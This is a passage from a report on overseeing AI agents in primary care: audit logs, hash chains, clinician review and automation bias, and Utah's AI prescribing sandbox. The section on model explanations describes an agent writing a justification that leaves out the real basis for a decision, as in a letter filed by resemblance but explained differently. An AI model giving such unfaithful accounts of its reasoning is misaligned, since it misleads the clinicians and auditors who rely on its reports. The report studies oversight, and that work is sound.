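The gate should make two log entries for each prescription, one before sending it to the EHR to record what it is about to do, and one afterwards to record what happened. If it logged only afterwards, a crash between sending and logging would leave a prescription with no record. An entry made only beforehand would not show whether the prescription exists.

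When an opening entry has no outcome, staff should check the EHR before anyone issues another prescription. If the gate cannot write the opening entry, it should block the action, as ClinGuard does.

### Detecting a changed entry

Someone who has made a mistake may want to alter the log. HL7 notes that servers holding AuditEvents would not generally accept updates or deletions, but an administrator with database access could still make them. A hash chain makes such a change detectable.

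A hash function turns text of any length into a short code. Changing one character of the text gives a completely different code, and with a modern function such as SHA-256 nobody can feasibly find another text with the same code. In a hash chain, each code depends on the entry and on the code before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is entry number i, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous code, ‖ means joining the two together, and H is the hash function.

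A toy version shows the principle. Let each entry be a number of tablets, start from 0, and calculate each code by multiplying the previous one by 7, adding the tablets and keeping the last two digits. The agent issues 28 tablets, then 56 by mistake, then 28:

| Entry | Tablets | Stored code | Code after someone changes 56 to 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| 2 | 56 | 52 | 24 |
| 3 | 28 | 92 | 96 |

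An auditor who recalculates the chain gets a code of 24 for the second entry, but the log has 52. If the culprit had replaced 52 with 24, the third code would no longer match, and correcting each code would create a mismatch in the next until the end of the log.

A culprit who controls the whole log could recalculate every later code. The practice should therefore send the latest code each day to someone outside it, such as the regional health authority. In the example, an outsider who holds the number 92 will notice if the log now ends in 96. Anyone correcting an honest error adds a new entry and leaves the old one in place.

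A hash chain cannot show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. If the gate recorded the wrong potassium result, the chain will preserve the wrong result.

### Decision2Care

The list of options the agent considered is the hardest field to fill in reliably, because most agents produce text that may mention only the option they chose. In November, *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presented a different kind of agent, Decision2Care, which makes decisions in emergency and intensive care without writing any text.

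At each step, a decision model receives the patient's information and a question with fixed answers, such as which disease is most likely or whether to order a particular blood test. It returns a probability for every answer. Ordinary software then applies fixed rules. It carries out the most probable action and orders a test if the probability reaches 0.5. The log records the question, the information available at that point, all the probabilities and the rule. A case involves 233 such questions on average.

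Bao and colleagues ran the agent on the records of 546 emergency admissions to a Boston hospital, covering 12 diseases. It reached the recorded diagnosis in 86.5 per cent of them, in a median of 2.2 seconds. MIRA-v2, an agent that reasons in text, scored between 86.1 and 91.7 per cent with three different language models and took over 90 seconds. The first agent, whose design is easier to audit, therefore did as well as the weakest version of MIRA-v2 and about five points worse than the best.

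One patient had abdominal pain soon after having their gallbladder removed. From the history alone, the model gave a probability of 0.89 to cholecystitis, which is inflammation of the gallbladder, even though the patient no longer had one. It gave pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung, a probability of 0.45 after a scan of the abdomen and 0.96 after a scan of the chest. A reviewer reading the log can see both the early mistake and the result that corrected it.

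The log was also useful for examining the agent's worst errors. Decision2Care kept 269 of the 546 diagnoses because its confidence in them was high enough, and marked the rest for a clinician. Four of the 269 were wrong. In each, the agent's confidence rose from below 0.5 to above 0.7 when one imaging report arrived. Without that report, it reached the correct diagnosis in three of the four. In the fourth, a case of pancreatitis, the agent had never ordered the enzyme tests for the disease. When Bao and colleagues added the enzyme result to the chart, the diagnosis stayed wrong, but the agent's confidence fell far enough to send the case to a clinician. A log of only completed actions would not have pointed them to the missing test.

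The study used past records, so it does not show that clinicians catch more errors with such a log. Bao and colleagues also have not checked whether diagnoses with a confidence of 0.7 are right 70 per cent of the time, and they may not be. The model can choose only among options its designers listed, so the log cannot show one they forgot. This is a small problem for prescription renewals, which have three or four possible results, and a bigger one for hospital letters, which can ask for almost anything.

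### What a model's explanation can prove

Most agents write text and can explain their actions, but Bao and colleagues, citing work by Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), caution that an explanation may omit the evidence behind the decision. An agent might file a letter because it resembles fifty others from the eye clinic, then write that the letter "contains no request for action". The log should keep the explanation but label it as text the model generated, not as the reason for the action, and a reviewer should compare it with the letter.

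Removing a fact and running the case again gives better evidence of which data mattered. When Bao and colleagues withheld the enzyme results from pancreatitis cases, accuracy fell by 54 percentage points, while withholding any other source made no difference. The agent had seen all of those sources, so a list of what it saw would not show which ones mattered. An investigator could test a misfiled letter by deleting a paragraph and checking whether the agent still files it the same way.

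One rerun of a request proves little because the same request can produce different answers. Across five runs, Decision2Care's overall accuracy stayed between 85.9 and 87.0 per cent, but its answers in individual cases sometimes differed. Finding that an agent misfiled a letter in 17 of 20 reruns would be much more useful. Reruns also require the original model version, which the supplier may have withdrawn, so the purchase contract should guarantee access to it for as long as investigators may need it.

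The policy gate is ordinary code, so it does not have this problem. The practice can show exactly why the gate allowed the ramipril prescription, using nothing the model wrote. It cannot prove in the same way why the agent filed a letter, because that decision depended on the model's judgement.

### Legal duties and retention periods

In the United States, the Security Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) covers most medical practices. Its audit-control standard, 45 CFR 164.312(b), requires mechanisms that record and examine activity in systems containing electronic health information, but it does not specify which fields to record. 45 CFR 164.308(a)(1)(ii)(D) requires regular review of records such as audit logs, without setting an interval. The US health department proposed a broad revision of the Security Rule in January 2025, so a deployer should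 check the wording in force.

The HIPAA Security Rule sets no retention period for audit logs as such. The six-year period that people sometimes cite, in 45 CFR 164.316(b)(2)(i), applies to written policies and procedures, and to records of any action, activity or assessment that the rule requires an organisation to document. That provision does not mention audit logs. A practice may still choose to keep logs for six years as a cautious policy, and other laws may require it to keep medical records for longer.

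The EU AI Act requires logging by systems it classifies as high-risk, which can include software regulated as a medical device. *Article 12*, in the European Commission's online text, requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to monitoring after sale and to the deployer's own monitoring. Article 12 lists minimum fields, including the people who verified a result, only for remote biometric identification, so the developer of a prescribing agent would have to decide which fields meet the general duty.

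Developers (called "providers" in the Act) and deployers must keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces the duty for developers, and paragraph 6 of the European Commission's *Article 26* contains the duty for deployers.

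None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the three articles without amending them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to products under Annex I, which include medical devices. A system already in use on the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly. However, if the system is intended for use by public authorities, its provider and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if its design has not changed.

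The duties for medical devices may be reduced before they take effect. By 2 August 2027 the European Commission must specify where product law already gives equivalent protection. In those cases it may limit Articles 12 and 19, but not Article 26. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would also change how Annex I lists medical devices. If they moved from Section A to Section B, none of the three articles would apply to them directly.

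Three voluntary ISO standards are also relevant. ISO 27789 (2021) covers the audit trails of electronic health records, and ISO 21089 (2018) covers trusted flows of health information. HL7 lists both as related to AuditEvent. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), on how organisations manage AI, includes a control on event logs. A practice that follows all three would still have to add clinical details such as the result of each policy condition.

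Six months is too short a retention period for primary care. A patient who drops off a monitoring list in January may not fall ill until the following winter, and by then the practice could lawfully have deleted the entry that explains why the patient was removed from the list. It seems sensible to keep each decision record for as long as the part of the medical record it explains. The technical trace is bulkier and holds more private text, so the practice could delete it after a year unless someone has reported a problem.

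### Who may read the log, and who must

An audit trail copies some of the most private parts of the medical record. The ramipril entry shows whether a woman says she is pregnant, and the trace contains whatever she typed into the app. HL7 warns that an AI's instructions and input may contain sensitive patient data. The draft sixth release of HL7's *Resource AuditEvent* also calls for tight control of access to the log.

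The practice can limit the exposure by storing a reference to a particular version of a test result instead of copying the value, provided the EHR keeps old versions. The practice can also keep the private text in a separate store and put only its hash in the chain, adding a random value to the text before hashing so that nobody can guess short entries. Staff can then delete the text when the law requires it without breaking the chain.

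Some people have to read the log, however, because a record that nobody opens will not protect the next patient. HL7 does not intend clinicians to use raw AuditEvents, so the software has to turn each one into a readable page. The following intervals are suggestions, since there is little evidence on how often practices should check:

- Software scans the log continuously. Within minutes it alerts the duty GP to an action without an outcome, a missed escalation deadline or a run of blocked proposals.
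- Each week, the policy's owner compares a sample of entries with the patients' records, including refusals and letters the agent filed as needing nothing.
- Each month, someone independent of the practice and the vendor verifies the hash chain, compares the gate's count of prescriptions with the EHR's and the pharmacy's, and looks for trends, such as more refusals among patients who need an interpreter.

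The weekly reading is the most likely to lapse. In the Decision2Care study, intensive care clinicians who had already studied the case took a median of 1.2 minutes to review each of the agent's mortality predictions. A GP opening an unfamiliar record might need two or three minutes, so twenty entries would take most of an hour. The practice should set aside that hour when it decides how much work to delegate. Once Article 26 applies, a deployer with reason to believe that a high-risk system presents a risk must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. In most practices, the first such reason would appear in the log.

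## Making clinician review effective

If the practice keeps ramipril renewals at A2, a GP releases each prescription, but her signature alone does not show that she judged it. A better test is whether she would also have signed if the agent had proposed 10 mg instead of 5 mg. If she probably would have, her approval was a formality and the agent made the decision.

### What a reviewer needs

An approval can pass this test only if the reviewer is competent to judge the proposal. For a ramipril renewal, that could be a GP or a prescribing pharmacist, but not a receptionist. The reviewer should also know how this agent tends to fail, for example by taking doses from old letters. Yang and colleagues include clinicians' skills in overseeing AI among their governance priorities.

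The GP also needs to see the relevant evidence. It should come straight from the record, like the facts that the policy gate checks, because the agent's summary may repeat the agent's mistake. The screen should show the result, its date, the current dose and the text of the patient's request. The GP also needs enough time to read them.

Refusing an agent's proposed action should take a clinician about as little effort as approving it. If approving a prescription takes one click, while refusing it means rewriting it and phoning the patient, a busy GP will tend to approve. The software should also pass refused cases to someone who can deal with them.

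GPs must also be able to refuse an agent's proposal without penalty. A practice can penalise refusal unintentionally by ranking GPs on how many proposals they approve, or by asking for a written reason only when they refuse. A GP's legal liability may make her more careful, but she still has the same amount of time for review.

Clinicians seem to expect this problem. *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* (Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 physicians and nurses in Germany, conducted between November 2025 and February 2026. The participants thought agents would relieve them of routine administration but add new work checking outputs and handling exceptions. They expected to remain responsible for the actions they delegated, and thought meaningful human control would depend on how their organisations arranged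 the work. All were volunteers, and much of what they said about agents was prediction rather than an account of experience.

### How often trained reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without properly evaluating it, and training does not remove it. In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. The researchers randomly selected half of the physicians and put errors into the recommendations they received for three of the six cases.

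*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians given flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, while those given error-free advice scored 84.9 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. The physicians given flawed advice put the right diagnosis first in 76.1 per cent of cases, compared with 90.5 per cent in the other group.

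These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation because they include three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss was probably larger among those who read the flawed advice.

The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether bad advice is worse than none. Other research suggests it is. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals. Correct AI support made accurate decisions much more likely, but incorrect support lowered accuracy significantly below what participants achieved unaided.

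Wrong AI suggestions can make clinicians much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed that a new AI product had suggested how suspicious each image was. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent. Very experienced readers did better, but their share still fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

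Neither experiment gives a catch rate that a practice could apply to prescription renewals. Reading a mammogram takes judgment, whereas a GP can compare a proposed dose with the current one in seconds. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, which suggests that a GP would catch a wrong dose more often than a misjudgment about a hospital letter. But the AI was wrong in half of the Pakistani cases and in 30 per cent of the later mammograms, and a GP whose agent is wrong once in fifty proposals has far less reason to stay suspicious.

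*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. In real-world pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they used. Many felt that the drafts reduced their burden, but measured time savings were inconsistent. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) describes a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 primary care conversations, which found that drafts often missed clinical context and could add editing work.

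Frequent editing is evidence that clinicians read the drafts, but a practice should not treat it as evidence that they catch errors. A GP can shorten a reply and soften its tone but still miss a wrong dose.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose an agent sends a practice 200 proposals a day, and a clinician spends 45 seconds on each. Suppose also that 2 per cent are wrong and the clinician catches 60 per cent of those. All four figures are illustrative.

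Review then takes 2.5 hours a day. Four of the day's proposals are wrong. The clinician catches 2.4 of them on average and approves the other 1.6, which adds up to 400 approved errors over 250 working days.

In general, for N proposals a day, t seconds per proposal, an error rate of p and a catch rate of d:

review hours = N × t / 3,600

errors that pass = N × p × (1 − d)

The table varies the agent's error rate and keeps the other inputs the same.

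| Share of proposals that are wrong | Errors a day | Caught | Passed | Review time per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 8 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 31 minutes |
| 2% | 4 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1 hour 3 minutes |
| 1% | 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2 hours 5 minutes |
| 0.5% | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 4 hours 10 minutes |

As the agent improves, fewer errors get through, but the clinician spends more time reviewing for each error she catches. The figures in the table also depend on her staying just as alert as errors become rarer, which is doubtful if she sees only one error a day among 200 proposals.

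Forty-five seconds is close to the time doctors already spend on each inbox message. *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages* reports that a primary care physician typically handles about 150 inbox messages in an hour and a half each day, or 36 seconds per message. That may be enough for a renewal if the dose and blood results are on the screen, but not for a GP to open an unfamiliar record and read a hospital letter. If each proposal took two and a half minutes, 200 of them would take more than eight hours, and the practice would need another clinician just to supervise its agent.

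The formulas do not account for a reviewer changing correct proposals into wrong ones. If she does this to a fraction f of the correct proposals, she adds N × (1 − p) × f errors. With f at 1 per cent, she would introduce almost two errors a day while catching 2.4, so 2.5 hours of daily review would prevent about half an error a day overall. Review reduces the number of errors only if p × d is greater than (1 − p) × f.

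### Physicians reviewing an AI's consultation

A Google study of the company's diagnostic system, AMIE, suggests that reviewers may make harmful changes. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested a restricted version called guardrailed AMIE, or g-AMIE, which takes a patient's history by text but must not give individual medical advice. A second AI agent screens each message for such advice before the patient sees it.

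After the conversation, g-AMIE writes a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A primary care physician reviews these at a convenient time, with the full transcript beside the note. The physician can edit everything except the transcript, then either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. g-AMIE takes the history without a clinician present, but its advice remains at A2.

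Actors played patients in 60 scenarios, each performed once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The clinicians worked under the same restriction on advice as g-AMIE. Twenty experienced physicians then reviewed the notes without knowing who had taken the history, and independent physicians rated the results.

Raters judged overall quality favourably in 68.3 per cent of scenarios for g-AMIE with a reviewer, compared with 43.3 per cent for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 35 per cent for the early-career physicians. Reviewing g-AMIE's work took about 40 per cent less physician time than a full text consultation had in an earlier study.

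However, the reviewers' edits made g-AMIE's diagnostic assessment worse in 13 of the 60 scenarios, made it better in four, and left it no better or worse in the other 43. Edits to the human clinicians' notes tended to help. Vedadi and colleagues suggest that this may partly be regression towards the mean, since a good draft leaves more room for an edit to do harm. The reviewers' edits also tended to weaken g-AMIE's choice of tests but improved its follow-up arrangements.

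The reviewers consistently corrected invented or misremembered details, and were much better at this than at correcting diagnoses. They could check details against the transcript, whereas a different diagnosis was often one physician's opinion against the draft's. This is a good reason to show reviewers the source evidence and ask them to verify facts before they rewrite conclusions.

The reviewers did not know which notes came from an AI, so automation bias in the usual sense cannot explain the results. The study also does not show how they would treat notes they knew came from an AI. They had no training in the task, and some wanted more ways to contact the patient or escalate the case. They also found reviewing hard work, partly because g-AMIE's notes were long. It would probably be harder with real patients whose records go back ten years.

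### Software that reviews the clinician

At Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, AI reviews the clinicians' work instead of the reverse. Clinicians write the notes and choose the treatment, and a tool called AI Consult checks both in the background. A green mark means no concern, and a yellow bell signals advice. A red alert interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge it but may then proceed without changing anything.

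*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 40,000 visits to Penda clinicians with and without AI Consult. Penda randomly assigned clinicians to the two groups within each clinic. Independent physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each came from. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. Two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. OpenAI, whose model AI Consult used, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

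At first, many clinicians did not act on the alerts. Penda compared clinicians who saw the alerts with a group for whom the software generated alerts but did not display them. At the start, 35 to 40 per cent of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved, so displaying the alerts had made almost no difference. Penda then made the software faster, appointed respected colleagues to coach others, and told clinicians how they compared with their peers. The share of visits with unresolved red alerts fell to 20 per cent among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at 40 per cent in the other group.

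The timing of the alerts mattered too. Penda first considered running the check when the clinician sent the patient to the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and taking it back was awkward. Penda instead ran the check when the clinician finished typing in a field. A GP who reviews an agent's proposals faces the same awkwardness if the agent has already told the patient that her tablets are on their way.

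Ranking clinicians by their unresolved alerts was part of Penda's success, but it would be risky to copy because it rewards clinicians for agreeing with software that was often wrong, or at least debatable. When the last alert about diagnosis was red, the independent physicians found a diagnostic error in only 46 per cent of visits. For treatment, the figure was 68 per cent. A clinician with no unresolved alerts may therefore have changed some sound decisions. It would be safer to rank clinicians on whether they were right to accept or reject alerts, though someone would have to review a sample of cases.

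A later randomized trial of AI Consult, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, measured patient outcomes. It enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers, the non-physician clinicians who provide most primary care in Kenya. According to ReachMD, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0 per cent of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that the quality of decisions and notes improved. With only about 200 treatment failures in all, the trial could have missed a modest benefit or harm, but it still gives reason not to treat fewer errors on paper as proof of healthier patients.

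### Which remedies are worth requiring

The order in which a reviewer sees information is one of the easier things to change. The screen could show the GP the potassium result, the current dose and the patient's answers first, and the agent's proposal only after she has looked at them. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that went further at two Nigerian clinics, where health workers drafted a complete care plan before they saw any feedback from a language model. Drafting first also preserves the unassisted plan, so researchers can count how often the AI's advice improved a plan and how often it made one worse.

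*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested the opposite order, showing suggestions while physicians were still gathering information, and reported a sign of overreliance. None of these studies compared the two orders directly, so the benefit of showing evidence first is plausible but unproven. Looking at five numbers before a renewal adds only a few seconds, but reading a ten-page letter before seeing the agent's summary uses up most of the time the summary would have saved.

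Adding the agent's explanation to the screen is a weaker remedy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. A signal from outside the agent looks more promising. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians worked on six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. For each recommendation, this group saw a rating and a coloured light based on the average judgment of three other language models.

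The physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is encouraging, but the trial cannot separate the effect of the light from that of the benchmark score. Researchers had also planted the errors, and other models may spot a planted error more easily than one they would have made themselves. If the other models share a mistake and the light is green, the GP could be less careful than with no light.

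A standard should ban approving several prescriptions with one click. The ban is easy to enforce in software, but it does not guarantee attention, since a GP can click forty times in two minutes. The software should therefore record how long each case was open and whether the GP looked at the evidence. Very short times are a reason to examine the GP's workload before criticising her.

Planted test cases are the most direct way to measure how often clinicians catch the agent's errors. Airports test security staff in a similar way, with software that inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans. In a practice, the software would occasionally show the GP a wrong proposal, such as a doubled dose, and reveal the test after she decides. The policy gate must block every planted proposal so that none reaches a pharmacy, even if she approves it. The planted errors should resemble those the agent makes,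 because a GP who catches an absurd dose may still miss a plausible one.

Small numbers limit what such tests can show. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, the best estimate of the catch rate is 60 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39 to 78 per cent. Several practices could pool their results to get a more precise estimate. The GPs should know about the tests, and the practice should use the results to improve the screen or the schedule. If it disciplines GPs over the results, they will start refusing sound proposals to be safe.

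A workload cap limits how many proposals a clinician reviews in a day, so that each gets enough time. If a GP has an hour a day for review and a proper review takes two minutes, she can review 30 proposals. The practice should base the cap on measured review times and decide in advance what happens to proposals above it. If they wait until the next day, the cap protects the quality of review but delays prescriptions for patients who are running out of tablets. The practice then has to provide more clinical time or give the agent less work.

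The remaining option is to review only the risky cases, which saves the most time but carries the most risk. Suppose a filter sends 40 of the 200 daily proposals to a clinician, and those 40 contain 80 per cent of the errors. She spends two minutes on each, and the extra time lets her catch 75 per cent of the errors she sees. She catches 2.4 errors a day, the same number as before, in 80 minutes instead of 150. If the filter is poor and the 40 proposals contain only half of the errors, she catches 1.5 and misses 2.5. These inputs are also illustrative, but the result depends heavily on how well the filter selects the proposals that contain errors. The other 160 proposals become delegated actions at A3, even if the practice labels them differently.

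*Tiered Agentic Oversight* (2025) describes a system in which AI agents do this sorting. It imitates a clinical hierarchy, with tiers of specialised agents that check each case and route it by complexity. The system did better than single agents and conventional oversight methods on five healthcare safety benchmarks. Tests of its parts showed that the lower-tier agents were crucial for safety, probably because a case they wrongly clear may go no further. Feedback from doctors raised the system's result on medical triage from 40 to 60 per cent without spoiling assessments that were already right, so a practice should not treat the tiers as a replacement for doctors.

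### When routine review does harm

A sceptic can accept all these remedies and still think routine review is a mistake. If the AI is more accurate than the person checking it, each check adds delay and may make the result worse.

The best-known evidence for this is *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), in which 50 physicians worked through up to six written cases, half of them with access to a language model as well as their usual resources. Physicians with the model had a median score of 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant (*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*). The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Some of the model's diagnostic performance was therefore lost when physicians used it to reach their own answers,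 and models have improved a great deal since then.

The physicians in the experiment used the model as a reference instead of checking a finished proposal, so the experiment does not quite test review. They may also have had little practice asking the model questions. The g-AMIE study is closer to a test of review, and its reviewers' edits worsened more diagnoses than they improved. Review also causes delay, which is a disadvantage when a patient is running out of tablets.

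Defenders of review reply that it does more than raise average accuracy. A patient may have consented to treatment on the understanding that a clinician would decide, and she may want someone who can explain the decision and change it. Review can also identify a person who accepts responsibility for the decision, and it can catch cases that no benchmark includes, such as the ramipril request that mentions a husband's death.

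The last of these seems the strongest reason, but it supports reviewing unusual requests carefully more than signing off every ordinary one. A 45-second approval that the patient never hears about does little for her consent, and it does little for accountability if the GP had no realistic chance of noticing the error. If a practice wants review to serve these purposes, it should tell patients who decides, give them a way to reach that person, and keep enough of the GP's time free for unusual requests.

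For routine renewals, a practice can test the sceptic's argument. It can estimate d by planting errors, and f by having a second clinician examine a sample of the reviewer's changes. If the reviewer rarely catches errors and sometimes spoils a correct prescription, the practice should change how she reviews or stop asking her to review renewals. If it stops, the renewals move to A3 and need the evidence that delegation requires.

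### Keeping the skill to review

Delegating routine work to an agent may also erode the skill clinicians need to review its proposals. A GP who has renewed thousands of prescriptions recognises an odd request partly because she has seen so many ordinary ones. If an agent handles the ordinary ones for five years, she will see only exceptions, and a newly qualified colleague may never build up the same experience. The colleague would still have the authority to refuse a proposal but might be less able to tell when she should.

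AI Consult offers some evidence that AI can have the opposite effect. Korom and colleagues measured the share of visits in which the tool's first response was red, before the clinician could react to it. This share fell from 45 to 35 per cent over the study among clinicians with the tool, and stayed between 45 and 50 per cent among those without it. The clinicians with the tool appear to have learned from earlier alerts. They may also have learned to write notes that avoided alerts, but independent physicians found fewer errors, which suggests that at least some of the learning was clinical.

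The difference may be that Penda's clinicians made a decision before receiving a correction, which is how trainees usually learn. A GP who approves an agent's prescriptions makes no decision of her own to correct. A practice could preserve some of that experience by sending a random one in twenty renewals to a clinician without the agent's proposal. At 200 renewals a day, that is ten cases, or about 20 minutes' work at two minutes each. Trainees should take a larger share, and the practice can compare their decisions with what the agent would have done.

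## Widening an agent's authority in stages

Before a practice stops asking a GP to sign each ramipril renewal, it needs evidence that the agent is safe without her approval. The usual way to get that evidence is to have a clinician approve every action at first, then check each one afterwards, and then check only a sample. Utah is running the most public trial of this staged approach, which includes ramipril.

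### What Utah waives

US law reserves prescribing to licensed professionals. Since 2024, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has been able to waive a state rule for one company and one product for a limited period, an arrangement called a regulatory sandbox. The agency that enforces the rule, here the Division of Professional Licensing, must agree. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists a first term of up to 12 months, with up to two extensions.

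Doctronic, a company that offers medical advice through an AI chatbot, received the first prescribing waiver and began renewing prescriptions in January 2026. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Despite the title, the parties signed it in October 2025. The AI may authorize renewals of Utah residents' existing prescriptions, and the Division will not treat this as unlawful practice while Doctronic keeps to the terms. Patients can still sue. Federal law also applies, though the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the FDA had signalled no plan to intervene.

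The Division also promises not to discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber on these renewals, provided the physician has no direct contact with the patient. The state has therefore set aside its rules on unprofessional conduct for that role in the Doctronic agreement, although the Office tells the public that every prescription goes out under a physician's licence and that the licensing standards for the responsible professionals are "untouched". A patient could still sue the physician, but the physician's name on the label offers less assurance than the Office's public answers suggest.

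The agreement also exempts the AI from the telehealth rule that a service must keep a medical record and make it available to the patient. Doctronic has agreed to log every decision point for review, but this helps the state more than it helps a patient who wants to know why the AI renewed her prescription.

### A ramipril renewal through Doctronic

A Utah patient who wants more ramipril opens an account, proves her identity and photographs the bottle. The software reads the label and compares it with pharmacies' dispensing records held by Surescripts, a national network. If the software finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it sends the case to a physician.

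Otherwise the AI asks why she takes the drug and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and blood tests. If her answers fit the guidelines, it approves a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply. It cannot change the dose or start a drug. She can ask for a physician at any point, and the pharmacist can refer the renewal to one.

The AI may not be able to look up her potassium result, because Surescripts shows dispensed drugs, not laboratory results. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) considered whether to require access to the patient's EHR. It acknowledged that such a record matters most in long-term treatment, but recommended only that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or take a free telehealth appointment. A patient who declines both can go ahead after giving a reason.

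One of the Office's grounds was that the list of about 190 permitted drugs already excludes those that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the list attached to the agreement includes ramipril and lisinopril, which both call for regular blood tests. It also includes the diuretic chlorthalidone, for which the memorandum proposes a blood test as a condition. The exclusion is therefore too weak to support the Office's argument. A missing potassium result stops the agent under the eight-condition policy described earlier, whereas Doctronic's process may base the decision on what the patient remembers.

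The list excludes controlled substances, injections and short courses of antibiotics. After criticism from members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards, the Office proposed further limits. For apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which can cause serious bleeding, it wanted screening questions before every refill, a first supply limited to 30 days, and a physician visit at about day 90. It also proposed dropping flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug. Flecainide and the headache drug butalbital have since come off the list.

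### The phases

The table gives the review schedule for the three pilots whose phases the state or the trade press has described in detail.

| Pilot | What the AI may do | Physician approves first | Physician reviews afterwards | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renew common long-term medicines | 250 renewals in each medication group | Every renewal for the next 1,000 patients | 5 to 10 per cent each month |
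| Legion Health | Renew certain psychiatric medicines | 250 requests, with over 98 per cent agreement | The next 1,000, with over 99 per cent agreement | A random sample each month |
| Nolla Health | Diagnose acne and prescribe creams and gels | 100 patients | Daily, in a stage set at 500 patients | A sample each week |

Phase 1 of each pilot is A2, because a physician approves each prescription before it is sent. Phases 2 and 3 are both A3. The move from phase 1 to phase 2 is the important one, because a patient may then take a tablet before anyone has checked the prescription. The move from phase 2 to phase 3 changes only how many of the mistakes the company finds.

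Doctronic's phase 1 originally covered the first 250 patients, whatever drugs they were taking. The Office then required 250 renewals in each group of drugs. The agreement lists at least nine classes of drugs, and if those are the groups, phase 1 requires about 2,250 reviewed renewals. This is an improvement, because 250 renewals of allergy tablets would reveal little about renewing blood thinners. But the agreement sets no pass marks for the measures it names for each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI.

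Legion's agreement sets pass marks. According to a summary from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Legion's AI may renew drugs such as SSRIs, a common type of antidepressant, but not benzodiazepines or antipsychotics. Patients who show signs of suicidal thinking, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects are sent straight to a clinician.

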